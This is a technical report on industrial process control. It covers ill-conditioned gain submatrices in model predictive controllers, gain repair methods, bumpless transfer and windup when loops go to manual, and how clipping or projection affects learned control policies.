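|---|---|---|---|
| None | u1, u2, u3 | 1.4 | – |
| u1 | u2, u3 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| u2 | u1, u3 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| u3 | u1, u2 | 38 | 10 |

Only one of the three possible freezes causes trouble, and nothing in the full matrix's condition number gives it away.

The condition number depends on units, which is a drawback. O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi (2022), in *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, calculate it for two MVs and two CVs on a debutanizer, a column that separates butane and lighter components from heavier ones. It is 11.7 in the plant's own units and 2.7 after they rescale each variable by the typical size of its moves. The relative gain is about 0.9 either way. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, show that large relative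 gains always come with a large condition number, whatever the units, but not the reverse. One of their examples has a condition number of 142 but small relative gains, and it is easy to control.

The relative gain is therefore the better warning for pairs. It is less useful for larger groups of variables, because calculating it requires inverting the matrix, which is impossible if any part is exactly collinear. There is no agreed threshold. O'Connor and colleagues consider 12 reasonable for a pair in an industrial controller, while others start to worry at 5 or 10.

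### How small errors grow

With an exact model, moves of +10 and −10 would at least have the intended effect. But if the true gain of u2 on y1 is 0.95 instead of the modeled 0.90, the same moves raise y1 by 0.5 instead of 1. The controller detects the shortfall and adds +5 and −5, which raises y1 by another 0.25. These corrections continue until the moves total +20 and −20, so an error of about 5% in one gain doubles their size.

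Larger gain errors are worse. If the true gain is 1.0, the moves have no effect on y1, and the controller keeps pushing both MVs until something stops them. Above 1.0, each correction moves y1 in the wrong direction. Below 0.8, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the swings grow. These figures assume that the controller corrects the whole error each time the plant settles. Real controllers make smaller corrections, but that does not help if the correction has the wrong sign.

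Skogestad and Morari cite a general rule that a relative error of −1/λ in a single gain, where λ is the corresponding relative gain, is enough to make the gain matrix collinear. For a relative gain of 10, that is a 10% error. But they warn that the rule can be too pessimistic, because errors in different gains are often linked. The gains of a distillation column may vary widely with operating conditions, but they vary together so that the matrix never becomes collinear.

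Skogestad and Morari worry more about errors in the moves themselves, which every plant has. If the controller asks for a flow to rise from 100 to 110 and it rises to 111, the flow is wrong by only about 1%, but the change is wrong by 10%. They think it unlikely that a real plant can get this error in the change much below 5%. In the small plant, suppose u1 moves 5% too far and u2 moves 5% too little, so the actual moves are +10.5 and −9.5. Then y1 rises by 1.95 instead of 1, and y2 rises by 1 when it should not move. The relative gains give the extra 0.95 in y1 as 10 × 0.05 plus 9 × 0.05. If both moves were 5% too large, the errors would nearly cancel.

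Skogestad and Morari conclude from this that a controller that inverts the plant model should never run a plant with large relative gains. MPC comes close to inverting its model when engineers tune it for tight control. Separate loops avoid the sensitivity, but they do not correct for the plant's directionality and may control the plant poorly even when the model is perfect.

### Bad subsets inside a good controller

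Engineers normally check the conditioning of the full gain matrix when they design a controller. In the small plant they would find 1.4 and look no further. The controller, however, rarely works with the full matrix. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, explain that a steady-state optimizer based on a linear program in effect solves a square problem, with as many active limits as MVs. The conditioning therefore has to be checked for the part of the matrix that connects the CVs at their limits to the MVs that are not at theirs. Freezing an MV, dropping a CV or even moving a limit changes that part.

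In a talk on their method, O'Connor and colleagues show how far the solution can jump. In an ill-conditioned example with two MVs, an operator lowers the high limit of one CV from 1.2 to 1.0. Before the change, the best solution was to lower the first MV by 10 and raise the second by 10. Afterward, it is to raise the first by 10 and the second by only 0.05. In a well-conditioned example, lowering a limit from 1.1 to 1.0 shifts the first MV's target by 0.35 and the second's by 0.3. Elnawawi and colleagues give a similar example, in which clamping a CV reverses the best move for one MV. They note that this could mean less feed or more steam on a real unit.

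Whether every subset can be checked in advance depends on the size of the controller. The refinery controller that Vargan and colleagues studied has 10 MVs and 19 CVs, which give about 20 million square submatrices, few enough for a computer to check. The cracker controller at the Burnaby refinery in Canada, which Elnawawi and colleagues describe, has 64 CVs and 44 inputs, some of them measured disturbances. If only 20 of those inputs were MVs, there would be about 10^19 square submatrices. Qin and Badgwell called a complete check nearly impossible in 2003, and it still is for controllers of this size.

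Most of these subsets never matter because their limits are never active together, but ill-conditioned ones are not rare. The debutanizer model has five inputs and eight CVs, which makes 280 two-by-two submatrices. O'Connor and colleagues found that 11 of these had a relative gain above 12. They also found 34 three-by-three and 36 four-by-four submatrices with condition numbers above 100.

Several of the bad pairs arise because two CVs measure nearly the same thing. One is an analyser for pentane in the top product, and the other is a pressure-corrected temperature that serves as a backup. Nobody notices a problem while both have wide limits. If the analyser drifts, one CV may reach its high limit while the other is at its low limit, and the controller then uses the tiny difference between their gains to try to satisfy both. Operators probably make such conflicts more likely when they tighten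 CV limits, because this brings one CV's high limit closer to the other's low limit. O'Connor and colleagues add that engineers may blame an inaccurate model and repeat the plant test, which is unlikely to help.

### What the controller can do while it runs

Since nobody can check every subset beforehand, Qin and Badgwell recommend that the controller check its current subset at every cycle and remove any ill-conditioning. Commercial products have done this in different ways, and the small plant shows how each one works. In every case u3 is frozen and the controller should raise y1 by 1 without changing y2:

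| Method | Move in u1 | Move in u2 | Change in y1 | Change in y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | +10 | −10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Singular value thresholding | +0.26 | +0.24 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Move suppression, weight 0.1 | +0.50 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Dropping y2 | +0.55 | +0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Singular value thresholding, which Honeywell's RMPCT uses, discards every direction whose singular value falls below a threshold. The controller then gives up independent control of y1 and y2 and controls only their weighted average. This keeps the moves small, and gain errors have little effect. For example, if the true gain of u2 on y1 is 0.95, y1 rises by 0.49 rather than 0.48. The result also depends on the CV weights, since a much heavier weight on one CV makes the average mostly that CV.

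The threshold is hard to choose. O'Connor and colleagues point out that a low threshold misses moderately bad pairs, while a high one may remove a weak direction that the plant needs.

Move suppression, which Aspen Technology's DMC-plus uses, penalizes large moves. In the table, the controller minimizes the squared errors of the two CVs plus 0.1 times the squared moves. With all three MVs free, this penalty barely affects control, since y1 rises by 0.96 and y2 by 0.01. After the freeze, both CVs rise by about half a unit with the same setting. An engineer who tuned the controller with every MV available would not have seen this effect.

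The table, however, shows only one calculation. If the penalty applies to each new move and the controller's target stays the same, the controller will move gradually towards +10 and −10, removing about 2.6% of the error in the weak direction each time. Move suppression then slows the large moves without preventing them. Engineers can adjust the penalty until the common subsets behave well, but Qin and Badgwell knew of no method for finding a setting that works for every subset.

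Pannocchia and Rawlings (2001) report in *Robustness of MPC and Disturbance Models for Multivariable Ill-conditioned Processes* that an older product, SMC-IDCOM, dropped the lowest-priority CVs until the rest formed a well-conditioned problem. If it drops y2, y1 meets its target exactly and y2 drifts by slightly more than one unit, which is at least easy to explain to an operator.

Aspen Technology's patent describes a more flexible approach. The engineer sets a robustness factor between 0 and 1, which determines how much profit the controller may give up to keep its targets steady. With a factor of 0.02, it may accept a solution worth 2% less than the best one if it is closer to the previous cycle's targets. If the targets still require a move in a weak direction, the controller relaxes the limits of the CVs involved, starting with the least important, by up to 2% of their permitted range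 at a time. If the MVs continue to swing, it doubles the move suppression. The plant loses some profit and may slightly exceed some limits, but the patent reports no plant results showing how much.

How well these checks work may depend on how the operator overrode the variable, because the controller still counts a clamped MV as available. If it calculates the conditioning from all the available MVs, as the cycle in Qin and Badgwell's survey suggests, it will still get 1.4 for the small plant after the operator clamps u3, although only u1 and u2 can move. Aspen Technology's method uses the currently active limits, so it should detect the problem.

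Pannocchia and Rawlings propose a remedy that doesn't change the CVs or their limits. They treat each prediction error as a disturbance at the plant's inputs, where errors in the moves occur, rather than at its outputs, as the usual correction step does. They simulated a distillation column whose gains imply a relative gain of about 35, with errors of up to 20% in each input. When one input moved 20% too far and the other 20% too little, the usual controller was slow to make a setpoint change in the weak direction. The modified controller performed well across the whole range of errors. The simulation covered only one column with no active limits, and the modified controller still has to make the large moves, but the results show that part of the damage comes from how controllers account for prediction errors.

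### Repairing the gains in advance

Engineers can also change the model before the controller uses it. In the small plant, they could raise the gain of 0.9 to 1.0. With u3 frozen, the model would then predict the same response for y1 and y2, and if their limits conflicted, the controller would drop the less important one. Or they could lower the gain to 0.8, which halves the relative gain to 5 and the moves to +5 and −5. If the true gain is 0.9, those moves raise y1 by only 0.5, and feedback has to supply the rest.

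The right choice depends on whether the weak direction is real, and an ordinary plant test may not show whether it is. Moving u1 and u2 separately gives gains of 1.0 and 0.9, and a 5% error in the second is nearly half the difference between them. In *Methods and articles for detecting, verifying, and repairing collinearity in a model*, an Aspen Technology patent, Zheng, Harmse and colleagues (2007) recommend testing the weak direction itself. In the small plant, engineers would raise u1 by 5 and lower u2 by 5, then see whether y1 rises by 0.5. If the plant proves nearly collinear, Zheng and colleagues make the model exactly collinear. If not, they make the model less collinear. Making a model collinear when the plant is not causes the controller to ignore something the plant can do.

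Working through the bad pairs by hand is tedious, since each gain belongs to many pairs. In their talk, O'Connor and colleagues change one gain from 6.1 to 6.6, which cuts the relative gain of one pair from 61 to 11. But the relative gain of a neighbouring pair that shares the changed gain rises in magnitude from 6.8 to 16.5. Deleting small gains can also cause problems. They cite a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers made the controller unstable by removing a gain that looked insignificant.

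Their solution, gain binning, adjusts the whole matrix in one pass. They first scale the gains so that the largest in each row is 1. Then they choose the highest relative gain they will accept, λ_max, and round every gain to the nearest value in this series, keeping its sign:

B_i = (1 − 1/λ_max)^i, for i = 0, 1, 2, …

For a limit of 12, the permitted values are 1, 0.917, 0.840 and so on. Any two gains now differ by a whole number of steps, so every pair is either exactly collinear or within the limit. No gain changes by more than about 4.35%. On the debutanizer, binning left 10 pairs exactly collinear and none above the limit. It also reduced the number of three-by-three submatrices with condition numbers above 100 from 34 to 2, and the number of four-by-four ones from 36 to 1.

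Rounding does not take the process into account. The analyser and the backup temperature correctly ended up collinear, but if their gains had been slightly different, one could have fallen into the next bin, giving the model a degree of freedom that the plant does not have. O'Connor and colleagues therefore treat binning as a first step, before engineers check the structure of the model and simulate the optimizer. In the small plant, binning every gain would make the problem worse, because 0.9 rounds up to 0.917, which raises the relative gain from 10 to 12. Engineers can avoid this by adjusting only the pairs that exceed the limit.

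An ExxonMobil patent, *Method for Model Gain Matrix Modification* (Hall, Peterson and colleagues, 2013), had already used the same series in logarithmic form. It applies the series to a column where steam and reflux control the impurities in two products. No gain changes by more than 3%, but the largest relative gain falls from 203.5 to 18.

The patent does not discuss that rounding the gains in this example reverses the weak direction, even though every individual gain keeps its sign. With the original gains, making both products one unit purer requires cutting steam by 13 and reflux by 16, but with the rounded gains it requires raising them by 1.1 and 1.4. Raising steam and reflux together normally improves separation, so the rounding seems to have corrected the model by luck. It could as easily have made a correct model wrong, and the controller would then have driven both products further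 off specification.

### The catalytic cracker case study

*Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, a thesis by Sanborn, examines what happens when variables drop out. It adapts an algorithm for ranking model parameters to rank MVs instead. The algorithm picks the most influential MV and subtracts from the others the part of their effects that the first can reproduce. It then picks the MV with the strongest remaining effect and repeats the process. If less than 5% of an MV's effect is independent of the MVs ranked above it, the algorithm replaces its gains with an exact combination of theirs, so the controller no longer treats that MV as having a separate effect.

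In *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2024), Harb, Sanborn and colleagues extended this to subsets of CVs and tried it on the model of a catalytic cracker with 8 MVs and 13 CVs. The full matrix was well-conditioned. They then removed every combination of up to six CVs, which gave 4,095 submatrices. They stopped at six because they assumed operators would switch the controller off if it lost more.

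Removing a single CV caused a problem in 4 of 13 cases. For example, the flows of light and heavy gas oil affect four CVs in nearly the same proportions. They differ mainly in their effect on a fifth CV, LC95, which responds to the light gas oil but not the heavy. If the LC95 sensor fails, the two flows become near duplicates. The algorithm made them exact duplicates by changing three gains slightly and a fourth by 22.4%. It flags any change above 20% for an engineer to accept or reject. Harb and colleagues assumed the engineer would accept this one, since a small gain estimated from a short test could easily be that far off.

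Altogether the algorithm changed 20 of the 43 nonzero gains, by 5.16% on average. It improves on Sanborn's version mostly by restricting the changes. A gain cannot change sign or shrink by more than 5%, and engineers can lock gains they trust. In one case the older version would have changed a gain from 0.51 to −0.10, and in another it would have replaced all the gains of an MV with zeros. The new version found no acceptable adjustment in either case and left those gains alone, but this also left some subsets ill-conditioned. With four or five CVs missing, it made no changes because no acceptable repair existed for any problem it found. Harb and colleagues left simulations of the controller with the new gains to future work, so it is not yet clear how much better the cracker would run.

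The study covers missing CVs but not frozen MVs. Freezing an MV can make a well-conditioned matrix ill-conditioned when the plant has more MVs than CVs. The small plant does, and freezing u3 raises its condition number from 1.4 to 38. Harb and colleagues say that removing MVs cannot have this effect, which is true of a full matrix with at least as many CVs as MVs, like the cracker's. But a plant with many CVs can have the same problem when only a few of them are at their limits.

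The algorithm would also be unlikely to catch this case. It never removes an MV, so it would not examine u1 and u2 on their own. Even if it did, it would not flag them, because 5.3% of u2's effect is independent of u1, just above the cut-off. Engineers would have to calculate the remaining system's conditioning themselves for the MVs that operators freeze most often, using the sets of limits that are usually active.

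## Switching one loop to manual and back without a jump

When an operator switches a PID loop to manual, the valve stays where the operator puts it. The PID controller and the optimizer above it still hold values from before the switch, and the optimizer may keep calculating new ones. If those values no longer match the plant when the operator switches back, the valve can jump. Switching without this jump is called bumpless transfer. It depends on tracking, which keeps a controller's stored values equal to what the plant receives while the operator is in control.

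### One loop through its modes

According to Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes*, a loop in cascade mode takes its setpoint from the controller above it, while a loop in automatic mode takes it from the operator or a program. In manual mode, the PID controller stops calculating the valve opening and the operator sets it. Override and hand modes take precedence over these three. Override mode typically puts the valve in a safe position, and hand mode applies when someone has taken over the valve from a station in the plant.

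Suppose the optimizer holds the reflux on the distillation column at 50 tonnes an hour, with the valve 40% open, and an operator suspects that the valve is sticking. The operator switches the loop from cascade to automatic and then to manual, closes the valve to 36%, and sees the flow settle at 46. Each switch on the way out and back is smooth only if certain values match:

| Switch | What must match |
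|---|---|
| Cascade to automatic | The operator's setpoint and the optimizer's last setpoint (50) |
| Automatic to manual | The manual valve signal and the last automatic output (40%) |
| Manual to automatic | The PID output and the actual valve opening (36%); the operator's setpoint and the measured flow (46) |
| Automatic to cascade | The optimizer's setpoint and the operator's setpoint (46) |

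*Section 8 Operation Examples*, from an ABB controller manual on ManualsLib, describes how tracking prevents a jump when a loop switches between automatic and manual. While the loop is in automatic, its manual value follows the automatic output. While it is in manual, its setpoint can follow the measured flow, and the output of the controller above it follows that setpoint.

Setpoint tracking is optional. Without it, the setpoint would still be 50 when the operator returned the loop to automatic, and the controller would start opening the valve to get there. Tracking prevents this movement but overwrites the old setpoint, so someone has to restore it.

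In the ABB arrangement, the upper controller's own setpoint also follows its measurement. That makes sense for a single-output PID controller, which cannot control anything while the lower loop is in manual. An optimizer should usually keep its purity targets, because it can still use feed and heat to hold them.

### Integral windup and back-calculation

A PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative part, calculates its output u from the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement:

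u = K e + I

dI/dt = (K / Ti) e

Here K is the gain, Ti is the integral time and I is the integral part, which keeps changing until the error is zero. This removes steady errors as long as the output reaches the valve. Suppose K is 2, Ti is 5 minutes, and the loop is in manual with the measurement 4 below the setpoint for 10 minutes. If the integral keeps running, it grows by:

(2 / 5) × 4 × 10 = 16

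The proportional part adds another 8, so the valve would open by 24 percentage points as soon as the operator switched to automatic. If the flow had returned to its setpoint just before the switch, the valve would still jump by 16. The flow would then have to stay above its setpoint until the excess integral was removed, for instance by 4 units for 10 minutes. This buildup, called integral windup, also happens in automatic mode when a valve is fully open and the controller keeps increasing its output.

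Stopping the integral in manual prevents the growth but not necessarily the jump, since the operator may have moved the valve in the meantime. Back-calculation solves both problems by pulling the integral towards a value that fits the actual valve opening. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) calls it one of the earliest methods and cites Fertik and Ross, who published it in 1967. In continuous form it adds one term:

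dI/dt = (K / Ti) e + (1 / Tt)(u_actual − u)

When the controller's output reaches the valve, u_actual equals u and the extra term is zero. In manual, the calculated output settles where the extra term cancels the integral action, which is K Tt e / Ti away from the actual opening. In the example, this difference is 1.6 points with a tracking time Tt of 1 minute, compared with 24 without protection. If the setpoint also tracks the measurement, the error is zero and there is no jump.

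A tracking time of 5 minutes, equal to the integral time, would leave a gap of 8. A shorter tracking time reduces the gap, but very small values make control worse, according to the documentation for the simulation software 20-sim. Its rule of thumb is a tracking time between the derivative and integral times.

Some controllers start the automatic output exactly at the manual value. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a function that does this even for a controller without integral action, unless an engineer disables it. If the error is still 4 at the switch, the valve in the example then opens by 1.6 points a minute without an initial jump.

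Another solution is for the controller to calculate only the change in its output and add it to the current valve position. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports an experiment with two such incremental controllers. Switching from manual to one controller, and between the two controllers, was smooth both at steady state and during a transient.

Windup can also affect the outer controller of a cascade. When the inner loop is saturated or in manual, the outer controller's output has no effect, but its integral term keeps growing. Leal, Hoyo and colleagues (2021) simulated the saturation case in *Double Back-Calculation Approach to Deal with Input Saturation in Cascade Control Problems*. After a large setpoint change, the inner controller's output stayed at its limit for 268 seconds without windup protection. Back-calculation within each controller reduced this to 145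 seconds. A common industrial method, which makes the outer controller track the inner loop's measurement during saturation, reduced it to 79 seconds.

That method needs logic to detect the saturation. Leal and colleagues instead feed the inner loop's excess output back to the outer integral. In their test with a disturbance, this reduced the accumulated error of the main measurement by 43% compared with the industrial method. The industrial method did no better than separate back-calculation. They simulated only one process and did not test a switch to manual, although they list mode switches among the causes of the same problem.

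### When the optimizer's setpoint has no effect

An optimizer has no integral part of this kind, but its correction for prediction errors can wind up in the same way. Suppose a loop is in manual, but the optimizer receives no signal of this. Raising the loop's setpoint by 1 would normally raise a CV by 1.5, so to raise the CV by 4.5, the optimizer raises the setpoint by 3. The CV does not move.

At the next calculation the CV is 4.5 below the prediction. The optimizer attributes the gap to a disturbance that will persist, as most products in Qin and Badgwell's survey do, and raises the setpoint by another 3 to overcome it. The same thing happens each time:

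| Calculation | Total change in setpoint | Predicted change in CV | Measured change in CV | Assumed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | +6 | +9.0 | 0 | −9.0 |
| 3 | +9 | +13.5 | 0 | −13.5 |
| 4 | +12 | +18.0 | 0 | −18.0 |

If the operator now returns the loop to cascade, its setpoint jumps by 12 and the CV starts moving toward a rise of 18, four times the rise set by the optimizer. The table assumes that the CV has time to settle between calculations. A real controller that runs every minute would move the setpoint in smaller steps and stop only at its limit.

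A loop in manual can cause problems before it is switched back. In the small plant with three MVs, suppose an engineer lowers the low limit of the expensive input u2 by 1.05. The optimizer saves money by lowering u2 by that amount, lowering u3 by 0.05 and raising u1 by 1, which should leave both CVs unchanged. If u1's loop is in manual, only u2 and u3 move, and both CVs fall by 1. The cheapest correction in the model is to raise u1 again, which also has no effect. Both CVs stay below their targets until u1's requested value reaches its high limit and the optimizer has to use u2 and u3.

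### The status handshake

To avoid this, the optimizer needs both the loop's mode and the input's actual value. The mode determines whether it can move the MV or must treat it as a DV. The actual value keeps its predictions correct. In the example with a gain of 1.5, the actual move is 0, so the predicted change is also 0 and no false disturbance appears.

The optimizer needs both the actual value and the mode. With only the actual value, it would request the same move of 3 at every calculation. The request would not grow, but the CV would stay off target and the other MVs would not take over. With only the mode, the optimizer would use the other MVs, but it would not detect that the operator had moved the valve by hand until the CVs had changed.

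In Siemens' larger predictive controller, engineers connect the setpoints of the PID loops to the controller's tracking inputs. The CascadeCut signal switches tracking on when a loop no longer follows the setpoint it receives from the controller, and a failed CV measurement can also switch it on. Rockwell Automation's *Primary Loop Control* describes a similar exchange between two PID loops, in which the lower loop sends an initialization request and separate windup signals for the high and low directions. According to Rockwell Automation's *Modular Multivariable Control (MMC)*, the same request can go to a multivariable controller, which then sets its output to the value it receives.

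*Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC en una planta*, a student thesis from Seville by Cuadrado Alvarado, reproduces Aspen Technology's documentation for DMC-plus. An operator can set an MV's service switch to "off" or "feedforward". Both stop the controller from moving the variable, but "off" also removes it from the predictions, so "feedforward" is usually the better choice for an MV with a working measurement.

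Another code shows whether the loop beneath an MV can still move up, down, both ways or not at all. The default is both ways. According to the documentation, engineers who cannot supply this signal should warn the control room that the MVs have no windup protection.

DMC-plus also keeps a running total of each CV's prediction errors, which can reveal a missing connection. In the example above, this total would rise by 4.5 at every calculation. A model error or a real disturbance can also raise the total, so an engineer who sees it rising should check whether the rise coincides with the moves of a particular MV, and then whether that MV's loop is following its setpoint.

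The handshake also works in the other direction, in case the optimizer fails. ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block* describes a loop that drops from remote cascade to automatic if the host system fails to send a setpoint with good status within a time limit. The loop then runs on its own setpoint instead of following an outdated one.

Automatic mode changes have their own risk, because a smooth one is easy to miss. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* describes a heater whose temperature reading went above its scale during a busy start-up. The control block switched to manual, its default response to losing a measurement, and held its last output. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and nobody noticed the mode change.

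### A simulated switch to manual and back

MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* shows the effect of feeding the actual input back to an MPC controller with one input and one output. The controller first brings the output to −0.5 and holds it there. At time 90 a simulated operator takes over, setting the input to −0.5 for 10 time units and then to 0. At time 180 the controller takes over again.

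In the first run, the controller stops optimizing during the manual period but keeps estimating the plant's state from the measured output and the actual input. When it takes over again, the input and output change smoothly. In the second run, the controller does not receive the actual input and keeps optimizing. Its requested input grows until it reaches a limit. Its estimate of the plant's state also becomes wrong because it is based on the requested input, which is not reaching the plant. At time 180 there is a large jump.

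The second run removes both the actual input and the signal that stops the optimization, so the demonstration does not show how much each contributes. The actual input is probably the essential one, since stopping the optimization would not correct the estimate. The simulated plant is also identical to the controller's model, while a real plant would leave some prediction error even with perfect tracking. MathWorks recommends that a system starting in manual stay there until the controller's estimate is accurate.

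The optimizer stops optimizing altogether in the first run, but it cannot do so in a partial override because it still has to control the rest of the plant.

### Returning the variable to the optimizer

Siemens recommends putting its predictive controller into service in a fixed order. The engineer first checks that the predictions start at the current CV values and, with the MVs constant, end where the CVs settle. The engineer then switches the predictive controller on while the PID loops stay in automatic with their own setpoints, so it begins by tracking those setpoints. It starts to control when the loops switch to external setpoints.

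The same order works for a single loop. The reflux loop returns to automatic with a setpoint of 46, the current flow, before it returns to cascade. If the operator wants to return the flow to 50 first, a ramp is gentler than a step. The function described in Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* has a built-in ramp that lets the operator enter a target and a ramp time.

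The operator should also check the optimizer's limits. Suppose the reflux is at 46 and its low limit is 48. When an operator turns on the whole DMC-plus controller with limit tracking enabled, the controller lowers the limit to 46, provided the engineers' own limits allow it. With tracking disabled, the controller does not control the reflux and treats it as a feedforward variable. Limit tracking works only when the whole controller turns on, so it does not help an operator who returns one loop to a controller that is already running. It also leaves the limit wider, and someone may need to change it back.

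Even perfect tracking does not prevent a jump when an operator releases a long-standing clamp. Suppose operators clamp u1 in the small plant, and over the next week changes in the feed would lower both CVs by 8. Raising u1 by 8 would be the cheapest response, but the clamp prevents it, so the optimizer raises u2 by 8.4 and u3 by 0.4, at an extra cost of about 25. If an operator then restores u1's full range, the optimizer immediately starts to raise u1 by 8 and reverse the other two moves.

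Here the optimizer has had the correct value of u1 all week, and the large move is economically right. But the move relies on the model to balance three large changes. If the true gain from u2 to y1 is 0.95 and the model uses 0.90, y1 falls by about 0.4 before feedback restores it. The fall could be greater if the model's timing is also wrong.

Opening the limit in stages reduces this risk. If the operator raises u1's high limit by 1 at a time and lets the plant settle between steps, the same gain error lowers y1 by only about 0.05 per stage. The operator can also stop if a CV responds unexpectedly or if the original reason for the clamp turns out to still apply. If the plant takes 20 minutes to settle, eight stages take nearly three hours, and the plant forgoes part of the saving during that time. Larger steps seem reasonable once the first one or two have gone as predicted.

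Siemens similarly suggests that, for the first switch to automatic, a cautious engineer can temporarily set narrow MV limits around the current values. Its controller can also limit how fast each MV moves, and DMC-plus can limit the distance between an MV's current setpoint and its steady-state target. These settings slow the return, but they do not replace staged limits. With a maximum distance of 1, the target would move ahead as u1 moved, and u1 would still cover all 8 units without anyone deciding that it was safe to continue.

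### Learned policies that use past actions

A learned policy whose action depends only on current measurements has no memory to wind up. It can still cause a jump when the loop returns from manual, because its first action may not match the valve's current position. If the policy outputs changes that the control system adds to the actual position, as in an incremental controller, the valve at least starts from where it is.

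Many policies also use past measurements and actions. Some receive a list of recent values, and others are recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. This lets them infer a disturbance from how the plant responded to earlier actions. If the list contains the actions the policy requested rather than those the plant received, the policy infers the wrong disturbance, much as the optimizer does. A requested move of 3 that produced no response would look like a disturbance of −4.5.

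To return smoothly, such a policy therefore needs a record of the actual inputs, including those the operator chose. A recurrent policy also has to keep updating its internal state during the manual period. If the operator overrides only one variable, the policy also needs that variable's status so that it can use the others to compensate. Its training should include such periods, because a history in which one input stays fixed for hours while the others move may otherwise be unlike anything it was trained on. Even a correct record would not then guarantee sensible actions. A related problem affects policies trained with a safety filter that someone later removes.

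*Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) replaces one linear controller with a simpler version while the flow is under control. It sets the new controller's internal state from signals recorded during the preceding transient, so that the new controller takes over with little disturbance. This calculation is possible because a linear controller has a known structure. The state of a recurrent network has no simple relation to the plant, so running the network on the recorded signals is probably the practical equivalent.

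There is little evidence on learned controllers. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* includes back-calculation in the structure of a PID controller tuned by reinforcement learning, so the windup protection does not depend on what a large network learns. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) deals with windup during training. If actions at a limit keep earning good rewards, training can push the policy's average action far beyond that limit. The paper proposes correcting the training with the difference between the requested and the limited action, but this does not address a return from manual.

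There seems to be no published test in which an operator switches one variable of a learned plant policy to manual and later returns it to the policy. An easy first test would be to run a policy through the MathWorks sequence twice, once with the actual inputs in its history and once with the inputs it requested, and compare the jumps at time 180.

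## What happens when a learned policy's actions are clipped or projected

When an operator freezes one input, MPC solves its optimization problem again with that input as a constant. A learned policy doesn't solve an optimization problem when it runs, so unless it receives the current limits as an input, it outputs the same action whether or not the plant can carry it out. Something between the policy and the plant then has to discard the part of the action that the operator has ruled out.

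A policy for the small plant with three MVs and two CVs has learned the smallest moves that produce any given change in the CVs. To raise y1 by 1 and keep y2 constant, it outputs moves of +0.28, +0.24 and +0.51 for u1, u2 and u3. If an operator is holding u3, only the first two moves reach the plant. y1 then rises by 0.49 instead of 1, and y2 rises by 0.51 instead of staying constant.

Feedback may not repair this. The measurements now show y1 too low and y2 too high. With all three MVs free, the smallest move that corrects this combination is almost entirely a rise in u3, so the policy requests another +0.51 from u3 and only about +0.01 and −0.01 from the other two. Each further action removes about 0.13% of the error. At one action a minute, halving it would take almost nine hours. (This assumes that the policy outputs changes, which the control system adds to the actual inputs.)

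Holding u1 instead does far less harm. The first action leaves both CVs 0.28 too low. The policy normally responds to that error by raising both u1 and u2, and the increase in u2 alone removes nearly half of the remaining error with each further action. After five more actions the error is about 0.01. The outcome depends on whether the policy's usual response to the new error uses inputs that are still free. A neural network has no gain matrix to show this, but engineers can find out by holding each input in turn in a simulator.

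MPC sometimes does little better than the clipped policy. With u3 frozen, a controller that uses singular value thresholding raises y1 by 0.48 and y2 by 0.50, almost the same as the clipped policy. But engineers can give one CV priority in MPC, which the clipped policy doesn't allow. With u1 frozen, MPC reaches both targets in one calculation by raising u2 and u3 by 0.53 each.

### When projection is the same as clipping

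Clipping is the simplest case of action projection, which replaces a disallowed action with the closest allowed one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as an optimization problem. For a plant in state x and a requested action u, the projection Φ(x, u) is the action ũ that solves:

minimize ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

When each input has its own high and low limit, projection can minimize the squared distance one input at a time, because that distance is a sum with one term per input. Projection then clips any input outside its limits and leaves the rest unchanged. Clamps and freezes are limits of this kind, so projection and clipping give identical results for them.

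The two methods give different results when the limit is on a CV, because such a limit involves several inputs at once. Suppose the operator allows y1 to rise by only 0.5. Projection reduces each of the three moves by an amount proportional to its gain on y1, leaving moves of +0.10, +0.08 and +0.33. y1 then rises by exactly 0.5, but y2 falls by 0.16. Halving all three moves would also have met the limit and would have left y2 unchanged. Projection does not choose that action because it is slightly further from the request, at a distance of 0.31 instead of 0.30, and projection minimizes distance in the inputs without accounting for the CVs that the policy was meant to hold.

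The result of projection also depends on units, since measuring one flow in kilograms instead of tonnes changes which action is closest. Simple clipping doesn't depend on units and needs no model of the plant, whereas projection onto a CV limit needs at least the gains. Markgraf and colleagues also assume that the allowed actions form a convex set, one without gaps or dents, because otherwise two allowed actions could be equally close. A pump that must either stop or run above a minimum flow breaks this assumption.

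### Action aliasing

If u3 cannot rise by more than 0.5, requests for +0.5 and +5 have the same effect. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, meaning that many disallowed actions map to one allowed action and so produce the same next state and reward. The aliased actions lie on a line at right angles to the limit if one smooth limit is active, and fill a region at a corner where several limits meet.

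Aliasing makes no difference to a policy that has finished training, but it can mislead one that is still learning. Many reinforcement learning methods train two functions together. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Training shifts the policy's action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. For a policy without randomness, the direction of improvement is:

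∇_θ J = E[∇_θ π(x) ∇_u q(x, u)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the expected total reward, π for the policy and q for the critic. E is the average over the states the plant visits.

Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of the requested action. A perfect critic then gives +0.5 and +5 the same value, and its slope between them is zero. If the best rise in u3 is 0.3, a policy that has drifted to +5 gets no gradient to move it back.

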